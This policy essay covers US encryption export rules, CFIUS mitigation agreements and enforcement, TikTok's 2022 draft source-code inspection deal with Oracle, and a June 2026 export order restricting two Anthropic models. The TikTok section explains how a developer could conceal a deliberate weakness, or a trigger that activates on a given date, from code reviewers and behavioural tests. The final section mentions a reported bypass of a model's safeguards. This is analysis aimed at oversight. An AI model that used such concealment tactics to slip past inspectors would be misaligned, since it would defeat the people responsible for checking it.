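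Officials still hoped to keep some limit on encryption exports. In December 1998 they persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. The following August a presidential advisory committee recommended a limit of 128 bits for such products. On September 16, 1999, the White House went further and said that, after a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers in all but seven countries, which it accused of supporting terrorism. The announcement surprised even many of the people who had campaigned for the change.

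The Commerce Department put the change into effect on January 14, 2000. "Retail" products, those sold widely and not tailored to each customer, could also be exported to foreign governments. Other products generally still needed a licence for government buyers. The government had 30 days for its review, and a company that had heard nothing by then could ship. The rule also exempted source code that had been made public without royalties, provided the department was notified. Critics had complained that an earlier draft left this out. That October, a further rule extended the exemption to free programs in compiled form (Federal Register, 2000).

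The weakened encryption remained in products after the rules that led to it had ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could force some phones and websites to fall back on export-grade keys, which by then took only hours to break. Software makers had built in the weak option in the 1990s and nobody had fully removed it. Kehl and colleagues use two such attacks, called FREAK and Logjam, to argue that the controls made Americans as well as foreigners less secure.

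### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau give the fullest list of causes, though they worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules. They emphasize SAFE, which had cleared its five committees and was heading for the House floor, and argue that the administration changed the rules itself to avoid a statute that would have limited its discretion. The timing is consistent with this, since the last committees had reported only eight weeks before the announcement. But the bill's 258 sponsors were 32 short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto in a full House, and the committees' versions contradicted one another.

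A veto would also have been awkward because Vice President Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, which disliked the controls. I think his campaign and the SAFE bill together are the likeliest explanation for why the administration retreated when it did.

The Bernstein case better explains the treatment of source code. The government had lost before the panel in May 1999 and risked losing in the Supreme Court. Twelve days after the new rule appeared, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for reconsideration. Diffie and Landau also mention the military's wish to buy cheap commercial products with good security, and open-source software, which was written by scattered volunteers and controlled by no single manufacturer. Both made the old policy harder to maintain, but neither explains why it ended that autumn. European governments removed most controls on trade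 among themselves and with close partners in June 2000. That was too late to explain the January rule, but Washington matched the change within weeks.

Kehl and colleagues give more credit to the campaign by companies, privacy groups and technical experts, and write that they got virtually everything they asked for. That is roughly true of ordinary software. But the new rules kept tighter control over equipment for large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau call the main target of American communications intelligence. The NSA gave up restrictions it could no longer enforce well and kept some that mattered more to it. The settlement lasted even after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, found no support and dropped the idea within weeks.

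### How the review works now

American law still requires a licence to export many encryption products to every country except Canada, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration. Most exporters avoid applying for one by using License Exception ENC, a standing permission with conditions. A company that skips a required filing loses the permission, and its export becomes unlicensed. BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025, sets out the main routes. None of them covers sanctioned countries such as Cuba and Iran.

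| Export | What the company files | When it may export |
|---|---|---|
| Products for internal use by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and staff | Nothing | At once |
| Most other encryption products, which the company classifies itself | For many products, a report by February 1 of the following year | At once |
| Encryption chips, programming toolkits, non-standard ciphers and forensic tools | A classification request with technical details | At once to favoured countries, after 30 days elsewhere |
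| Large network equipment, products customised for governments and tools for breaking into networks | A classification request with technical details, then sales reports twice a year | At once to favoured countries, after 30 days to most private buyers elsewhere |

A company that makes network equipment able to encrypt at least 250 megabits of traffic a second with keys longer than 80 bits answers a technical questionnaire and files its request online. It may then ship to a German telephone company the same day, and to a private Brazilian one after 30 days. It needs an individual licence to sell to a sensitive part of the Brazilian government, as a BIS chart shows. The company can work this out before it designs the product, which exporters could not do under the munitions list.

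If BIS has not told the company within 30 days of registering a complete request that the product is ineligible, the company may export it. Under the key-recovery rules, a product stayed blocked if BIS did not respond.

BIS can stop the 30-day clock by placing a request on "hold without action" if it needs more information or has another reason related to classifying the product accurately. Diffie and Landau complained that the original rule's grounds for extra time were vague enough to allow discrimination, and the present wording is hardly narrower. But an official must now act to impose the hold, so an unread request no longer delays a sale. BIS can also ask for technical information after the 30 days, and a company that does not answer within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, can lose its permission. Under BIS's *Part 740*, the bureau may suspend or revoke any licence exception without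 notice on national-security grounds, and may order a shipment back.

Officials have simplified the system several times. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) abolished the special licence exception for key-recovery products as obsolete and excused some short-range wireless devices from review. A rule in the Federal Register (2010) let companies export most mass-market products as soon as they had registered with BIS, instead of waiting 30 days, and report them once a year. A BIS chart, *License Exception ENC (740.17)* (2012), still lists registration as the first step, but the current rule has dropped it. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* still required the annual report in August 2026. According to BIS, a company that lengthens the keys in a product the agency has already classified needs no new review and only has to send notice before exporting the new version.

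The rule never names the NSA, but it assigns the review of all classification requests and reports to an "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the agency has its headquarters. The sales reports give the buyer's name and address and the quantity sold, with exceptions for free downloads, banking and exports to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Companies that sell components to certain foreign manufacturers must also describe what those manufacturers are building, if they know. The NSA can no longer keep most strong encryption from foreign customers, but it learns how the more sensitive American products work and who has bought them.

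## CFIUS mitigation agreements: conditions, monitors and penalties

CFIUS, which screens foreign investments for security risk, clears some of them only if the parties sign a mitigation agreement, a binding contract that sets security conditions. These conditions can determine who sits on the company's board, where it keeps its data and which suppliers it may use. CFIUS can stay involved in a company's affairs for years, whereas a company that exports encryption deals with its reviewers when it has a new product and otherwise mostly sends them reports.

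President Gerald Ford created CFIUS in 1975 to monitor foreign investment, and its main powers came from three later statutes. In 1988 the Exon-Florio amendment added section 721 to the Defense Production Act, letting the president suspend or prohibit a foreign acquisition that might impair national security. The president then delegated the investigations to CFIUS. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 wrote the committee into law and authorized it to impose conditions. According to Treasury officials cited in GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), earlier agreements relied on the government's general power to make contracts. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended reviews to some minority investments and land purchases, made some filings mandatory, and required officials to plan how they would monitor each agreement.

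Nine agencies vote on the committee. The Treasury chairs it, and the other members include the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security departments.

### What a clearance is worth

Most filings are voluntary, but if the parties do not file, any member agency can open a review of a deal within the committee's jurisdiction, even after the deal is completed, and the president can then order the investor to sell. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the parties have a "safe harbour", which means that neither the committee nor the president will review the deal again unless, for example, the parties made a material misstatement or seriously broke their mitigation agreement.

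Without that protection, the president can undo a deal years after it closes. Suirui International bought the American company Jupiter Systems in 2020, and President Trump ordered Suirui to sell it in 2025. In January 2026 he blocked the Chinese-controlled company HieFo's 2024 purchase of semiconductor production assets from EMCORE, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients.

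CFIUS officials look for deals that haven't been reported to them, using classified intelligence, commercial databases, news stories and tips from the public. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, they identified thousands of possible cases that year, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. Since officials request so few filings, investors who file probably do so more to avoid a costly forced sale than because they expect their deals to be found.

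Filing is mandatory for some investments in companies that work on "critical technologies", which the rules define largely by reference to export-control lists. A company's export classifications can therefore determine whether its foreign investors must file. Filing is also mandatory for some investors in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. All of these powers depend on a foreign investor, so CFIUS cannot review a company with only American owners and no foreign buyer, however dangerous its technology.

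### From filing to decision

Parties to a simple deal can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. In 2025 it cleared 92 of 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. Parties to a complex deal usually start with a full notice. They send CFIUS a draft, receive comments and then file the formal version.

CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal after it accepts the notice. It can then open an investigation of up to 45 more days, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. If the committee still sees a risk that conditions cannot resolve, it may refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. A case can last 105 days, or 120 with the extension.

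Withdrawing and refiling a notice restarts the deadlines. Suppose CFIUS accepts a notice on March 1. The review would end in mid-April, the investigation would end in late May, and the president's deadline would fall in mid-June. If the parties withdrew the notice in late May, before the investigation ended, and CFIUS accepted a new one a week later, the president's deadline would move to mid-September.

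Parties often withdraw a notice and refile it. In 2025 they filed 207 notices and withdrew 61, nearly all of them after an investigation had begun. They refiled 51 of the 61. In most cases CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. Withdrawal needs the committee's approval, so both sides have to agree to the extra time. But the parties have little choice if the alternative is a referral to the president, and delay harms them more than it harms the committee.

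Most cases are much quicker. CFIUS cleared 67 per cent of the deals it considered in 2025 within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when the legal deadlines stopped because Congress had not funded the government. Three such lapses in late 2025 and early 2026 delayed active cases for more than 120 days in total. An encryption exporter can usually ship after 30 days without an answer, but an investor has no safe harbour until the committee concludes its work.

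### What the agreements require

CFIUS adopted conditions for 25 notices in 2025, about 12 per cent of the total. Fifteen of these, or 7 per cent of all notices, were clearances with a mitigation agreement. The other ten involved deals that the parties had abandoned, or temporary protections during a review. Kirkland & Ellis puts the share of clearances with agreements at 9 per cent because it counts a refiled deal only once. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between years should use the same one.

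CFIUS does not publish its mitigation agreements. The best outside evidence of their contents comes from GAO's auditors, who read a sample of 19 and caution that it may not be typical.

| What the agreement required | Agreements out of 19 | Example or usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who met set criteria | 17 | Nominate a security officer within 14 days, who must be a US citizen with no other nationality and eligible for a Secret clearance |
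| Access for government inspectors | 16 | Let officials enter facilities, examine records and systems, and interview staff |
| Specific policies or procedures | 11 | Limit what the American company could tell its foreign owner |
| An outside auditor or monitor | 8 | Pay a monitor to check on site that the company was replacing certain software |

The number of conditions depends on the risk. If the Pentagon worries that a foreign owner will stop making a part it needs, the agreement may only require the company to keep making the part and to warn officials of any change. All four agreements of this type in the auditors' sample had the same two basic terms. Agreements that protected data were longer because they also had to specify who could see the data and how the company would keep everyone else out.

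Some agreements give officials a say in business decisions. A company may need their approval before its foreign owner buys more shares, and may be allowed to move stored data only if they don't object. It may have to buy certain products from authorised vendors, or consult officials before closing a business line. The agreement can also put a government-approved security director on the company's board.

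Under a proxy agreement, an investor can own a company without controlling it, because people acceptable to CFIUS exercise the investor's voting rights. Kirkland & Ellis notes that the 2025 annual report was the first to name this arrangement. The committee's lists of typical measures do not include source code inspection, which TikTok offered in a draft agreement.

By law, CFIUS must base its conditions on an analysis of the risk each deal poses. It must also consider whether officials will be able to verify and monitor compliance over the long term.

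### Who checks

The Treasury normally shares responsibility for each agreement with at least one other agency, which takes the lead. The Defense Department has the most agreements. Officials require regular reports and visit companies, where they interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records and test whether access controls work. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists. The Treasury added its own office of scientists, engineers and data experts in 2025.

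The company's own employees and contractors do much of the daily oversight. Security officers make sure that staff follow the agreement, and must report suspected violations to the government. Outside monitors work with the company continuously, while auditors examine its compliance over a fixed period. The company pays both the monitors and the auditors, which saves public money but gives them a reason to keep the company happy. CFIUS tries to limit this problem by approving the people a company nominates, commenting on their work plans and requiring them to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.

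GAO found that the number of agreements had grown faster than the government's ability to monitor them. There were about five in 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022. The Defense Department wanted each of its officers to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. Treasury officials thought they should generally visit a company at least once a year, but for many agreements they visited only every three years. The Energy Department sometimes let another agency lead on cases in its own field because it lacked the staff.

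The committee's annual reports show how much monitoring it has done since then.

| Year | Agreements and conditions monitored at year's end | Site visits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 43 | 4 |
| 2024 | 242 | 79 | 5 |
| 2025 | 234 | 40 | None disclosed |

At the 2024 rate of 79 visits a year, officials would need about three years to make one visit per agreement. At the 2025 rate of 40, they would need nearly six. Kirkland & Ellis attributes the fall mainly to lapses in government funding, but only 43 days of those lapses fell in 2025. The 2023 figure was also low, so 2024 may have been the exception. Forty visits is a small number for agreements that often depend on physical barriers and controls on computer access, although site visits are only one way to monitor a company and some simple agreements need few or none.

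GAO made five recommendations, and the Treasury accepted them all. According to GAO's follow-up, the Treasury had carried out three by mid-2025. The committee had agreed to consider every two years whether each agreement was still necessary, its members had begun meeting twice a year to discuss staffing, and the Treasury had written down goals for its monitoring staff. The Treasury had not finished analysing how many people it needed or settled on a common procedure for deciding penalties.

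The missing procedure matters because all the committee's members must agree to a fine, although a single agency can order a company to fix a problem. Officials told the auditors that they had struggled to reach consensus in some cases, which delayed action and used up staff time.

### The $60 million penalty

CFIUS announced its largest penalty, against T-Mobile, in August 2024. T-Mobile, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, had signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 over its merger with Sprint. According to CFIUS's enforcement page, between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the government's efforts to investigate them and limit the damage. The committee concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

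T-Mobile described a smaller problem. According to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), the company said that technical problems while it was combining its systems with Sprint's had affected information from a small number of law-enforcement requests. It said the data never left the law-enforcement community and that it had reported the matter "in a timely manner". Even a limited leak could be serious, because data about such requests can show whom investigators are watching. But CFIUS did not publish the agreement or describe the harm, so outsiders cannot judge whose account is more accurate.

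CFIUS sent T-Mobile the first penalty notice in 2023, about two years after the last violation, and the public heard about the fine a year later. The committee usually keeps companies' names secret, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) noted that naming T-Mobile broke with that practice. T-Mobile had already made its agreement public, which allowed the committee to say more.

Under the rules at the time, CFIUS could generally fine a company up to $250,000 per violation or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. T-Mobile and Sprint had valued their merger at about $26 billion, so the $60 million fine was far below the maximum. But it was about two-thirds of the $90.8 million in fines that CFIUS lists for its nine published cases since 2018. Before 2023, CFIUS had announced only two penalties in nearly 50 years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last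 Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024).

The published cases do not quite match the annual totals. CFIUS's annual report for 2024 lists five penalties that year, four for breaking agreements and one for false statements, but the enforcement page lists only four. For 2023, the page lists three penalties and the annual total is four. CFIUS may have counted the T-Mobile penalty in 2023, when it sent the notice. That would close the gap for 2023 but widen the one for 2024.

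Other cases show what conduct CFIUS punishes. One company paid $990,000 because it twice failed to keep a promised statement about its foreign ownership on its website. Another paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left nobody to serve as security director. In a third case, sensitive assets did not go to the protected subsidiary that was supposed to hold them. The parties agreed to an $18 million fine, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the foreign investor agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary.

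Many violations lead only to a warning letter. CFIUS has sent such letters to a company that failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property, and to one that transferred assets to a foreign-controlled company in breach of an order. Both violations sound similar to ones for which other companies paid millions. The committee says it generally reserves letters for first-time, inadvertent and limited violations with little potential for harm. This distinction is reasonable, but the public descriptions are too brief to show whether officials apply it consistently.

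CFIUS can also reopen a deal it has cleared, which many companies would fear more than a fine. It can ask a court for an injunction or require a company to report its future deals for up to five years. In November 2024 the Treasury issued a rule that raised the maximum fines, but CFIUS disclosed no penalties for 2025.

### Lawsuits and bargaining

The most important court challenge came from Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners. In 2012 it bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near restricted Navy airspace, and told CFIUS only after the purchase. The committee ordered Ralls to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Neither gave Ralls the evidence behind the orders.

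In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the president's order had deprived Ralls of property without due process. The government had to tell the company about the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond. This is more than the Invention Secrecy Act offers an inventor before a secrecy order. But the government could still withhold classified evidence, and the CFIUS statute bars courts from reviewing the president's judgement that a deal is dangerous. The parties settled in 2015.

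Ralls therefore won a fairer procedure, but no court ruled on whether its wind farms threatened the Navy. That procedure may not save later investors' deals. Suirui did not obey the order to sell Jupiter Systems, so the Justice Department sued. A federal district court rejected the due-process arguments of Suirui's parent company and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward. Kirkland & Ellis advises clients to assume that their practical remedy is to negotiate with the committee.

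Investors have some bargaining power because they can walk away with their money. In 2025, the parties abandoned ten deals after withdrawing their notices, three of them for commercial reasons. In the other seven, either CFIUS could not find conditions that would resolve the risk, or the parties refused the ones it proposed. Since 15 notices ended in a clearance with an agreement, investors who receive terms seem to accept them more often than not. The November 2024 rule lets the committee set deadlines for answering its proposals, which makes it harder to stall for better terms.

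### Duties without an end date

A company that has signed a mitigation agreement may find it difficult to leave. The agreements generally have no end date. The law requires officials to review them periodically and end those that are no longer necessary, but GAO found that CFIUS had no common procedure for doing this. Requests to end an agreement typically took many months, during which the company had to keep paying its monitors and security staff. CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025, and at that rate it would take about ten years to end the 234 that remained.

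In his America First Investment Policy of February 21, 2025, President Trump told the administration to stop using overly bureaucratic, complex and open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries. He said agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that a company could complete within a specific time. He also promised faster treatment for investors from allied countries, provided those investors kept their distance from America's adversaries.

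A fixed end date works for a condition such as moving data to an American server or selling a sensitive subsidiary. It works less well for a continuing risk, since a foreign owner who might misuse customers' data this year might also do so in ten years. For adversary countries, the policy is to restrict more of their investments in strategic industries. That saves the government from monitoring those companies indefinitely, but it also blocks some deals that officials might once have cleared with conditions.

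In its first year, the policy had little visible effect on the number of agreements. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with an agreement in 2025, compared with 16 in 2024. Its examples of new conditions still included annual reports and independent audits. The newer agreements may be shorter, but the committee does not publish how long each one lasts.

### Nippon Steel

The agreement with Nippon Steel seemed to conflict with the new policy. President Joe Biden blocked the Japanese company's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. Trump ordered a new review, and in June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a mitigation agreement.

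Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, keep U.S. Steel's headquarters in Pittsburgh and give American citizens a majority of its board seats. The government also received a "golden share", which carries special rights but no ordinary financial stake. It lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters, transferring jobs or production abroad, cutting the promised investment or closing some plants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the share as perpetual.

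These conditions go well beyond keeping sensitive technology or data from a foreign owner. Supporters can argue that the country needs steel in wartime, and the law directs CFIUS to consider whether domestic industry can meet defence needs. A veto over plant closures fits that purpose, but a requirement to keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh is harder to justify on security grounds and looks more like a concession to local politics.

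Kirkland & Ellis warns against treating the case as a template, because it involved an unusually public dispute, a lawsuit by the companies and a change of president. Those circumstances make the deal's route unusual, but the case still shows how much an investor may accept after a president has blocked its purchase. The law ties conditions to the security risk, but a company that has agreed to them to save its deal has little reason to challenge them in court as excessive.

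## TikTok's proposed security agreement: inspecting source code by contract

The public knows more about TikTok's proposed mitigation agreement than about any other, though CFIUS never signed it. In August 2022 TikTok offered to let Oracle, an American software company, inspect the source code of its video app and run the American service on Oracle's servers. About 170 million people in the United States used the app each month. Engineers at TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, changed the code continually, so Oracle would have had to keep inspecting it.

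CFIUS had power over TikTok because ByteDance had bought an earlier video app, Musical.ly. The committee began asking about the purchase in 2019 and concluded in summer 2020 that TikTok could not do enough to reduce the risk. That August, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American service. ByteDance (2020) objected in court that the government was using its three-year-old purchase of a different business to force the sale. Trump also tried to ban transactions with the company under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law that had supported the encryption controls, but two courts found he had exceeded his authority.

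In February 2021 the D.C. Circuit, which was hearing the challenge to the sale order, paused the case so that the Biden administration could negotiate. Its later ruling in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) cites TikTok's count of at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations. In September 2022 The Washington Times (2022) relayed a report that the two sides had reached a preliminary agreement without a forced sale. TikTok's lawyers later said that CFIUS had "ceased any substantive negotiations" after receiving the August draft, according to the Dayton Daily News.

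### The American subsidiary and Oracle

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I* (2024) reproduces the draft agreement of August 23, 2022. Within 180 days of signing, ByteDance would set up a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, with its own American headquarters and no offices shared with ByteDance. The subsidiary would control access to Americans' data, handle content moderation that required such data, and manage daily compliance with the agreement. The government could reject its senior managers. The subsidiary would still belong to TikTok's American company, and so ultimately to ByteDance.

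Oracle would be the "trusted technology provider". TikTok would pay for its work, as companies under mitigation agreements usually pay their monitors, but the draft included terms meant to keep Oracle independent. TikTok could not dismiss Oracle without the government's written consent. Oracle could tell officials directly if it lacked the money for the job, and ByteDance could not stop it from talking to them in private. TikTok and ByteDance could not give Oracle a stake in their companies.

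A second firm, the source code inspector, would search the same code for weaknesses and report every quarter. The American subsidiary and Oracle would choose this firm, though the government could object, and TikTok would put the firm's fees in escrow each year. A separate monitor and several auditors would check other parts of the agreement. Ama Adams, a CFIUS lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Forbes in 2023 that government inspections and an outside monitor were fairly typical, but that she had never seen an agreement go so far in setting up a structure with "allegiance to the United States".

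### From source code to a running app

ByteDance would keep writing the code and would have the exclusive right to alter it. It would place a continuously updated copy in a secure facility called a transparency center, where Oracle could see every change. The main center would be in the United States, and supporting centers would be allowed in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. At least one location would have to be on Oracle's premises. Source code could not leave the center.

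Software inspectors have to make sure that the code they read is the code that runs. A program called a compiler turns source code into instructions for a computer. A dishonest company could show inspectors clean source code and then compile something else. Under the draft, only the American subsidiary and Oracle could compile TikTok's code. ByteDance would also have to list every component and its origin. Oracle would check the list and sign it digitally, and the servers could run only code with a signed list.

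Oracle would have 180 days from when the subsidiary began work to complete its first inspection, so the inspection could end nearly a year after signing. ByteDance could keep updating the code during that time unless Oracle decided that the updates would delay the inspection. The inspection would not count as complete until Oracle had examined the updates too.

Oracle had to inspect later updates to the app on users' phones before TikTok released them. TikTok could put updates on its servers first, and Oracle then had up to 30 days to finish inspecting them. The rules probably differed because servers change often and a change there is much easier to reverse than one on millions of phones. But the most sensitive part of the system, the recommendation engine that chooses which videos each person sees, ran on the servers. A harmful change to it could have affected users for a month before Oracle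 finished inspecting it.

If Oracle found code it believed was malicious, it would tell the government before it told ByteDance. This would give officials a chance to study the code before ByteDance could remove it or explain it away.

### What could still go to ByteDance

The draft divided users' information into three classes. "Protected" data covered nearly everything TikTok collected from Americans, including private messages, location, contacts and typing rhythm. It would stay in Oracle's cloud in the United States, with limited exceptions. Within 18 months, TikTok would delete records of what each person had watched or liked. ByteDance would hand over its existing protected data, destroy its own copies within 120 days of confirming the transfer, and let an auditor check that it had done so.

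ByteDance could still receive "public" data, such as videos and comments that users had chosen to publish, and "excepted" data. Excepted data included engineering and business statistics, some details of purchases made through the app, and scrambled phone numbers and e-mail addresses that helped direct Americans to the American service. TikTok needed some of these exceptions because Americans could watch foreign videos and buy from foreign sellers. The agreement would therefore restrict the flow of data to China without ending it.

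The government's deadlines mostly favoured TikTok. If officials did not object to the rules for the transparency center within 14 days, or to the contract with Oracle within 45, their silence counted as consent. The deadlines were paused during a government shutdown. Some decisions, such as adding a new type of excepted data, still required written consent. This division was sensible because a wrong decision about office procedures is easy to correct, but nobody can retrieve data once it has gone to China. The agreement would have ended only when the government decided to end it.

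### Shutting the service down

ByteDance had three days to respond if Oracle, the monitor or the government asked it to change code that broke the agreement. If it refused or did nothing, Oracle would look for another way to secure compliance. If Oracle found none, it would announce that it would suspend all or part of the service in two to four days. ByteDance could stop the suspension by fixing the problem or getting a government waiver. A majority of the Security Committee, which oversaw the subsidiary's compliance, could also stop it by certifying that it was unnecessary.

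The government would have a separate power to order a shutdown, which TikTok called a "kill switch". The company's expert described it as a unilateral remedy unmatched in scale by other CFIUS agreements, available if TikTok ran uninspected code or broke the rules on protected data. The government's witness replied that officials could not use it based on their own intelligence about a threat. These accounts can both be true, because officials would need evidence of a listed breach to order a shutdown, even if they suspected a danger.

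### Why the government refused

According to the D.C. Circuit, officials' main objections were that some data would still reach China and that ByteDance's executives would still direct the American business. Officials also did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises and thought they lacked the visibility and resources to detect violations. They predicted that the subsidiary's staff would not resist demands from China's government, even if the staff knew who was making them.

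In the dispute over code, government lawyers put the source code at about two billion lines and said Oracle had estimated that a full review would take three years. To finish in that time, Oracle would have to review about 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance kept changing the code. In its petition, which CBS News quoted, TikTok referred to "millions of lines" that thousands of engineers had written over several years.

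TikTok replied that Oracle could use standard industry methods to speed up the work and that the draft required a first inspection within 180 days. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary flaws, because reviewers can scan code automatically, spend most of their time on the parts that handle sensitive data, and then concentrate on what has changed. It is less reassuring if a programmer deliberately hides a weakness, because they can put it where reviewers are least likely to look and make it resemble an honest mistake. The deadline also does not make the inspection more thorough.

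The problem was permanent because TikTok depended on its parent, ByteDance, for its code. TikTok's own witnesses said ByteDance would remain in complete control of developing the code, including the recommendation engine, with staff in both China and the United States. When the government described the engine as based in China, TikTok correctly replied that it was stored in Oracle's cloud in the United States, but ByteDance still wrote it. TikTok also argued that the government was asking for the impossible, because TikTok's American business could not feasibly rebuild the platform without ByteDance and China had vowed to block a sale of the algorithm.

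TikTok told the court that it had voluntarily spent more than $2 billion on protections for American users. It set up the subsidiary and moved the American service to Oracle's cloud without waiting for a signed agreement. The spending is evidence that the company took the plan seriously, but weaker evidence that the plan would have worked against pressure from Beijing, the risk that worried officials.

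### Inspecting code and testing behaviour

Adding reviewers would not have resolved one of the government's objections. Officials believed that even if Oracle verified every line of code, China could use the platform's commercial features to influence Americans in ways that a code review would not reveal. For example, TikTok's staff could already promote chosen videos by hand, and an employee would use the same software to promote a video for a foreign government as for an advertiser.

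Code inspection also has limited value for a recommendation engine because much of what the engine does comes from training. The draft defined the engine to include its "statistical weights and parameters" as well as its code. An inspector can read the code that ranks videos and confirm that it sends no data abroad, but still not know which videos it will favour, because that depends on weights learned from users' behaviour.

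The draft partly addressed this problem by requiring TikTok to train the engine only in Oracle's cloud and having Oracle regularly test whether the software and its data matched the documentation. But a finding against TikTok could not rest "solely on outcome-based evidence". If Oracle had run thousands of test accounts and found that the app rarely showed them videos critical of China's government, it would still have needed evidence that the software departed from its documentation or TikTok's published policies.

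TikTok had a fair reason for wanting the clause, since machine learning can produce lopsided results that nobody intended, and users' own tastes affect what they see. But the clause ruled out relying on the kind of evidence most likely to expose manipulation by a company that wrote both the software and the documentation. If ByteDance did not correct a confirmed discrepancy, the section on the engine let the government publish the finding after giving ByteDance two days to comment.

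Testing the app's behaviour can show that it treats one subject differently from another, but it may not explain why, and it covers only the situations the testers thought to try. A hidden instruction that takes effect on a particular date could pass every test before then, but an inspector might find it in the code. For a system that learns, inspecting the code is therefore best suited to finding secret access and forbidden data transfers, while only tests of its output can show what it tends to do.

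### The courts and the executive's judgement

Congress ended the negotiations with a law, signed on April 24, 2024, that would ban TikTok starting January 19, 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that the First Amendment required the government to use the draft agreement instead of a ban, because the agreement would restrict less speech.

The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument on December 6, 2024. It assumed the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which an alternative counts only if it would work equally or almost equally well. The court treated the disagreements about Oracle's inspection, the subsidiary's independence and the shutdown power as disputes about judgement. Even if TikTok were right about every disputed fact, the judges wrote, they could rule for the company only by overriding the government's assessment of the risk, which they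 called "wholly inappropriate" after more than two years of negotiations.

The court deferred heavily to the government on a question that engineers could partly have tested. For example, officials could have hidden flaws in a sample of the code and measured how many Oracle found and how quickly. This would not have shown whether ByteDance was trustworthy, but it would have reduced the speculation about the inspection. The court's reasoning is stronger on trust and foreign pressure, which could not be tested this way.

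The judges also saw a constitutional problem in the agreement itself, because the power to stop the service would entangle American officials in the daily operation of a major communications platform. A sale would end foreign control without giving officials that role. If a company offers the government deeper supervision to avoid a ban, a court may therefore treat that supervision as a drawback of the offer.

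The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. It assumed that the First Amendment applied but used a less demanding test than the appeals court had. It relied on the danger from China's access to Americans' data and did not need the argument about manipulated content. The justices gave the government latitude to choose among remedies, so the government did not have to show that the draft agreement would have failed. Neither court decided whether Oracle could have inspected the code adequately.

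### The joint venture

Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law. In September 2025 he approved a plan to transfer the American service to a new joint venture, which took over in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's 20 per cent limit. Americans hold a majority of the board seats.

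The venture is responsible for Americans' data, content moderation and software security. It said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud, and that Oracle would help review the source code continually. Much of the 2022 technical plan therefore survived under different owners. The algorithm came from ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture, and ByteDance's side of the business kept advertising and online shopping. The law forbids cooperation with ByteDance in operating the algorithm, so the value of the separation depends on how much help the venture still needs from ByteDance's engineers.

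The 2022 draft barred TikTok and ByteDance from giving Oracle any stake, so that the company inspecting the code would not profit from the app's success. Oracle still reviews the code but now owns part of the business. It has less reason than ByteDance to serve China's government, but more reason than an outside inspector to avoid a finding that would interrupt the service.

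## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

CFIUS had power over TikTok because the app had a foreign owner. When the government wanted to restrict two AI models made by Anthropic, an American company, it used export controls instead. The government treated foreign customers as recipients of an export, even though they used the models over the internet and never received a copy.

### Eighteen days in June

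Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That testing was voluntary and did not protect the company from a later order.

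On June 12, after a reported bypass of the safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which notifies a specific company that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access to it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations.

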